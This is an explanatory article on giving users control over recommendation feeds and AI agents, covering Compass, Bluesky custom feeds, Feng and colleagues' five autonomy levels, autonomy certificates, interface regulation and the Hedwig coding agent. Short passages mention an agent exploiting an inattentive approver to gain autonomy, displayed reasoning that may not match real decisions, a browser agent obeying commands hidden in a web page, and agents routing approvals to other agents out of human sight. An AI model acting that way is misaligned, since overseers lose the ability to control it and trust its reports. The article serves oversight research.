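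Compass is a browser extension meant to bring YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, closer to what people want after some reflection. A user might ask to "see more" scientific facts and "avoid" video games. A model describes each upcoming video from its title, other metadata and three still images, and the software compares the description with the user's preferences. If the match is uncertain, Compass asks the user about the video while they are watching. It also suggests new preferences, for example when someone dislikes a gaming clip after watching several.

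The extension then acts on these answers. If fewer than 6 per cent of videos in a 48-hour period match a "see more" preference, Compass searches for matching videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab, so that YouTube will recommend more. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass itself inserts matching videos into the feed. Before videos appear, it removes any the user wants to avoid.

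In a ten-day study, fifteen people each had up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version that had the same basic functions but left them to revise their preferences and restart the steering on a separate page.

| Average per person | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos that matched "see more" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |
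| Changes to existing preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

All the differences except usability were statistically significant. There was no significant difference for "avoid" preferences or in how purposeful people felt their scrolling was. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the sample was small and came from a university population. The feed results partly reflect the 107 videos that Compass inserted directly, which the manual version could not do.

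The most useful finding is that the seven users of the manual version changed an existing preference only once between them. One forgot that the system was there. Compass users made 92 changes, 73 of them inside the feed. A settings page may therefore give people control that they rarely use.

### Who does the work?

In 2021, Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool with sliders for filtering abuse in game voice chat, and one Twitter user asked why the onus should be on the user. Jhaver and colleagues share some of this concern. They oppose leaving all filtering to individuals because people without the time or digital skills to set up filters would be worse off. They want platforms to provide sensible defaults. But in a survey they cite of 983 US adults, 52.4 per cent preferred a personal setting to the platform's default moderation for hate speech.

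The lab has tried to reduce the work with shared word lists, suggested edits and questions inside the feed. Users can also let someone else do the work. On Bluesky, a social network with more than 45 million users, anyone can publish a custom feed for others to follow. Researchers call such outside services "middleware" because they sit between the platform and its users.

For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and analysed 88,302 feeds. Some creators see their feed as a way to deliver useful posts, so they set it up and mostly leave it alone. Others use a feed to build a community, where they welcome newcomers and moderate discussions, and one compared the role to a librarian's, keeping the place tidy and making sure nobody is yelling.

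Feeds in which the creator had recently posted had a median of 11.94 interactions per post, compared with 1.56 in other feeds. Zhou and colleagues connect this to community-building, but a lively topic could attract both an active creator and an active audience.

The researchers estimated subscribers from likes, because Bluesky doesn't publish who follows a feed. By that estimate, only 49,069 of the feeds had any subscribers. Half of those had three or fewer, and 121 had more than 1,000. A few unpaid hobbyists therefore choose posts for a large share of the people who use custom feeds. Some pay for servers, and they lack the detailed data on user behaviour that Bluesky has. Most rely on keywords, so they face the same problems as people who write word filters. Some of those interviewed didn't fully understand their own matching rules and avoided changing them.

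Following a feed takes far less effort than building one, but it makes the user dependent on the feed's creator and often on whoever runs the software the creator uses. Earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite found that one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85 per cent of Bluesky's custom feeds in 2024.

### Who is protected, and what do people miss?

A personal filter leaves posts online, so if someone hides a false rumour about themselves, their friends and employer can still see it. Tools for creators are a partial exception, because FilterBuddy and Puffin can remove comments for everyone who watches a creator's video. The people interviewed in 2023 agreed that platforms should take down the worst content, such as calls to violence, for all users.

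Jhaver and colleagues reply that personal tools do not excuse platforms from moderating. They also think platforms might leave more borderline posts up if users could easily filter them, which they say could benefit free speech. But anyone without a filter would be worse off, which makes good defaults even more important.

Personal control might also narrow what people see. One interviewee already considered her feeds "too much of an echo chamber". Barua and colleagues found no significant difference in the variety of videos between Compass and the manual version. One Compass user, whose feed was full of classic rock, began to see videos on electronic music production after asking for them. But a ten-day study of 15 people is too small to rule out narrowing, and participants mostly asked for particular topics, not for more variety. Custom feeds can also broaden what people see. One art feed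 on Bluesky shows only posts by people with few followers, whose posts a popularity-based feed might rank low.

People who fear missing something could have posts labelled instead of hidden, which Jhaver and colleagues suggest as a middle ground. Kevin Feng and colleagues tested one kind of label in a 2023 experiment with 595 participants. The label showed where a picture or video came from and how it had been edited (its provenance), as the industry's Content Credentials labels do. Complete edit histories made people more doubtful of deceptive media, but incomplete histories also lowered trust in truthful media. Because a picture with gaps in its record may still be truthful, these labels can mislead people unless their design makes clear what missing information means.

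## How should users and AI agents divide control?

Compass already acts for its user when it watches YouTube videos in a background tab. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a filter's, since it might buy the wrong ticket rather than hide the wrong comment. Kevin Feng had worked on case repositories and policy prototyping before he and his advisers, Zhang and David McDonald, began studying how much control users should give agents.

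Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design choice and doesn't simply rise with capability. They define it as how far developers design an agent to work without its user, so even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and act on intentions, which a lack of tools can restrict. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

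The Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, is part of a project on how advanced AI might harm or strengthen democratic freedoms. The essay supports its claims with argument and worked examples and includes no user study.

### Five roles for the user

Each level on the scale takes its name from the user's role.

| Level | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent asks | Control the user keeps |
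|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | User, with help on request | Before any action it suggests | The whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, on tasks they divide between them | Often, as the work goes on | Editing the agent's work and taking over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Mostly the agent | When it needs expertise or preferences | Pausing the agent and requesting changes |
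| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent | When it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approving or refusing, and setting conditions in advance |
| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | Never | Reading the activity log and switching the agent off |

The essay's example is a research report on the economic effects of generative AI. A more everyday example would be Maya asking an agent to arrange a weekend away for her family. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

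1. As an operator, Maya decides to look at trains first and hotels second. The agent summarises reviews when she asks, but it doesn't choose a hotel, because the choice depends on her preferences.
2. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan and has it compare trains while she looks for a hotel. If it searches for the wrong dates, she can take over and correct them.
3. As a consultant, she answers questions, such as what the family wants from a hotel. She can ask for an earlier train home, but the agent makes the change.
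4. As an approver, she hears from the agent when it needs her password for the rail company's website, and again before it pays. It has already picked the hotel, so she can only say yes or no.
5. As an observer, she receives the details of a trip that the agent has booked. She could have followed its progress and shut it down, but she had no way to ask for a different hotel.

Feng and his co-authors recommend level one for high-stakes expert work and for people who want to learn a skill. Level four suits tasks with many small decisions, where a mistake does little harm. They think the risks of level five outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allow exceptions, such as an agent in a closed test environment.

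Their example of level two is Cocoa, a research tool that Feng and Zhang developed with several colleagues. The user assigns each step of a plan to themselves or the agent. The Cocoa paper won a Best Paper award at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, according to Feng's department (University of Washington HCDE, 2026). The award goes to the top 1 per cent of submissions.

### Autonomy certificates

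The essay also proposes holding developers to a level through an "autonomy certificate", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a company or an AI evaluation non-profit such as METR, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

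For these tests, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, a tester gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help. The least help the agent needs to succeed determines its level.

This procedure partly measures capability, which the essay treats as separate from autonomy. If a developer installed a better model and left every control as it was, the agent might pass with less help and move up a level, even though its autonomy, as the essay defines it, had not changed.

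Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A team of only level-one agents would wait for instructions. Level-five agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or audit them. The essay favours a mix of levels, or many level-two agents working together.

However, its definition of a user includes other AI agents, so a booking agent with a level-four certificate could send its approval requests to a travel-planning agent, and Maya might never see them. Certificates would therefore limit each agent's independence without guaranteeing that a person oversees the team.

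### Regulating the interface

Users have these kinds of control only if the product provides them. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose that governments require certain features in agents' interfaces. Similar rules already exist for other products. Several countries, for example, require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button.

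The researchers examined 22 systems that use tools to carry out work in several steps. Some were commercial products, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Cursor, Manus and Gemini Deep Research, and others were research projects such as Cocoa. Three of the authors collected screenshots and grouped similar features, which gave six design patterns that a regulator could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
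- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it
- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise work on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, and the agent collects less information
- rules set by the user, for example on which actions need approval, that override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions
- a memory that the user can easily find, inspect and correct
- a sandbox (a sealed-off workspace) for agents with deep access to a computer, with a display of whether it is still secure.

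The paper advises regulators to start with the features that companies have the least reason to offer. Many products already show the agent's reasoning because this makes them easier to use, but few report on the state of the sandbox. It also recommends testing the rules on users, in case they backfire, and preparing AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to check that companies comply.

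Some of these features might satisfy a rule without giving users much control. The reasoning an agent displays may not match how it reached its decision. Watch mode can require a person to be present but can't make them pay attention, and the paper compares this to Tesla drivers who keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander. Most of the features are already in products, so the survey is good evidence that companies can build them, but it did not measure whether they prevent harm.

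Earlier in 2025, Feng and Zhang were among nine organisers of a workshop on AI governance at CHI in Yokohama, which Microsoft lists for 27 April. Feng, Pang and colleagues set four challenges in the workshop proposal, *Sociotechnical AI Governance*: to anticipate the most serious risks, identify who should lead the response, design tools for it and evaluate whether they work. *Regulating AI* (2026), a paper on US state policy and human-computer interaction, cites the proposal. This shows that it reached other researchers interested in policy, but not that it affected any state's law.

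### An agent that learns when to ask

No fixed division of control can suit every user or every part of a task. *Hedwig* (2026), which Zhang co-wrote with Shukla, Feng and Wang, surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. But 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review, which gave them reason to keep watching the agent.

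The team built Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. Hedwig runs on the programmer's computer but uses a language model in the cloud.

1. The programmer writes rules in ordinary language. Hedwig turns a rule such as "never write to files in this folder" into a hard limit, which its software enforces whatever the language model proposes. Softer advice, such as a preference for reusing existing code, goes into the model's prompt when it is relevant.
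2. Hedwig records what the programmer approves, refuses and corrects. A small statistical model, separate from the language model, uses this history to score each proposed action. It considers 13 features, including the size of the change and whether it affects security.
3. The score determines what happens next. In the published demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently above 0.90 and asked the programmer below 0.20. In between, it went ahead but marked the action for later inspection.
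4. The programmer can inspect these settings and withdraw trust from one part of the project without resetting the rest.

As with PolicyKit, separate software checks an action before it takes effect. The language model can't see the scores, and it can't approve its own work by arguing that a change is safe.

The researchers evaluated Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real programmers. They gave Hedwig 20 made-up decisions from each and had it complete two small tasks involving 11 changes to files. They compared Hedwig with Claude Code, which received the same preferences as written instructions. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes called for a check-in.

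| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Shukla and colleagues argue that a missed check-in is worse than an unnecessary one, which takes the developer about two seconds. By that standard, Hedwig did better than Claude Code for the cautious developer but worse for the permissive one. Each figure comes from a single run, and Hedwig started with a history of decisions that Claude Code did not have. The researchers call the evaluation illustrative.

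According to the paper's explanation of its figures, the learned weight on risky types of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and towards check-ins for the permissive one, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

A study with real users would also have to account for careless approval. If a tired programmer accepts everything, Hedwig may treat this as trust and ask less often. It records how carefully people review changes, but nobody has yet shown that this solves the problem. The 2025 essay describes a more serious version, in which an agent with its own aims exploits an inattentive approver to gain more autonomy.

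### One product at several levels

The clearest documented use of the five levels is in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of agents already on the market. The Index used the levels to help select 30 agents, each of which had to reach at least level two, and to describe how the agents work. This isn't independent adoption, because Kevin Feng of the University of Washington, who co-wrote the Index, is almost certainly the lab's Feng.

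The Index relies on public information and correspondence with companies, not on experiments. It places most agents at a range of levels:

- ChatGPT Agent works at levels two to four.
- Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, works at levels four to five.
- HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at levels one to three while someone designs an agent, and at level five once the agent starts automatically.

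A level therefore describes an agent in a particular mode, not a whole product. Staufer and colleagues warn that people may not realise when a request takes them from a simple conversation to an agent acting on the web. A certificate that gave only the product's highest level would not help them much in noticing that change.

The Index also draws on a rival scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, which measures how much a system can do independently. A system in the middle of that scale can perform most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. The Index equates this with Feng's level two, where user and agent share the planning and the work, but it sounds closer to level three, where the agent does most of the work and consults the user. A scale of independence is more useful for judging what a system might do unsupervised, while designers can use the user's role to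 decide which controls to build.

Another approach is to inspect an agent's code. Feng and colleagues agree that this is cheaper and avoids the risks of running the agent, but argue that it misses how the agent and its user interact.

The user's role is also a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do, so a risk assessment has to consider the agent's tools and surroundings as well as its level. Breeze can reach level five, but it works mainly with a company's internal databases, which limits the damage it could do outside. Comet visits websites that anyone can write, and security researchers found that it could follow commands hidden in a malicious page. Feng and his co-authors point out that if a level-four agent can generate revenue after one simple approval, it is about as risky as a level-five agent that needs none. For Maya, approving the payment protects her money, but it comes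 too late if the agent has already given her passport details to a fake hotel site.

### Approval over hours and in teams

People seem to want a say while an agent is working. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues in which 81 per cent of 48 participants preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch mistakes at the checkpoints, or that they would still read checkpoint requests carefully after several hours.

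Many products give users limited means to monitor or stop their agents. According to the Index, only 10 of the 30 agents provide detailed records of their actions. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that can work autonomously do not. Breeze is one of the four, even though an off switch is the only control that Feng's scale requires at level five. Some business platforms let users stop all their agents at once but not individually.

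Teams of agents make the problem worse. If 20 agents each ask for approval every ten minutes, their supervisor gets a request every 30 seconds, and nobody could check a complicated code change in that time. Hedwig's method might remove the routine requests, but the prototype can't yet delegate work to other agents, and a test with 11 changes is too small to show how well the method would work for a team that makes thousands.

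Asking users for approval probably works best for decisions that are rare, easy to understand and hard to reverse. Some browser agents already ask for approval only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. For the rest of a long run, users probably get more protection from limits the agent can't override, such as a spending cap, and from a separate stop button for each agent.
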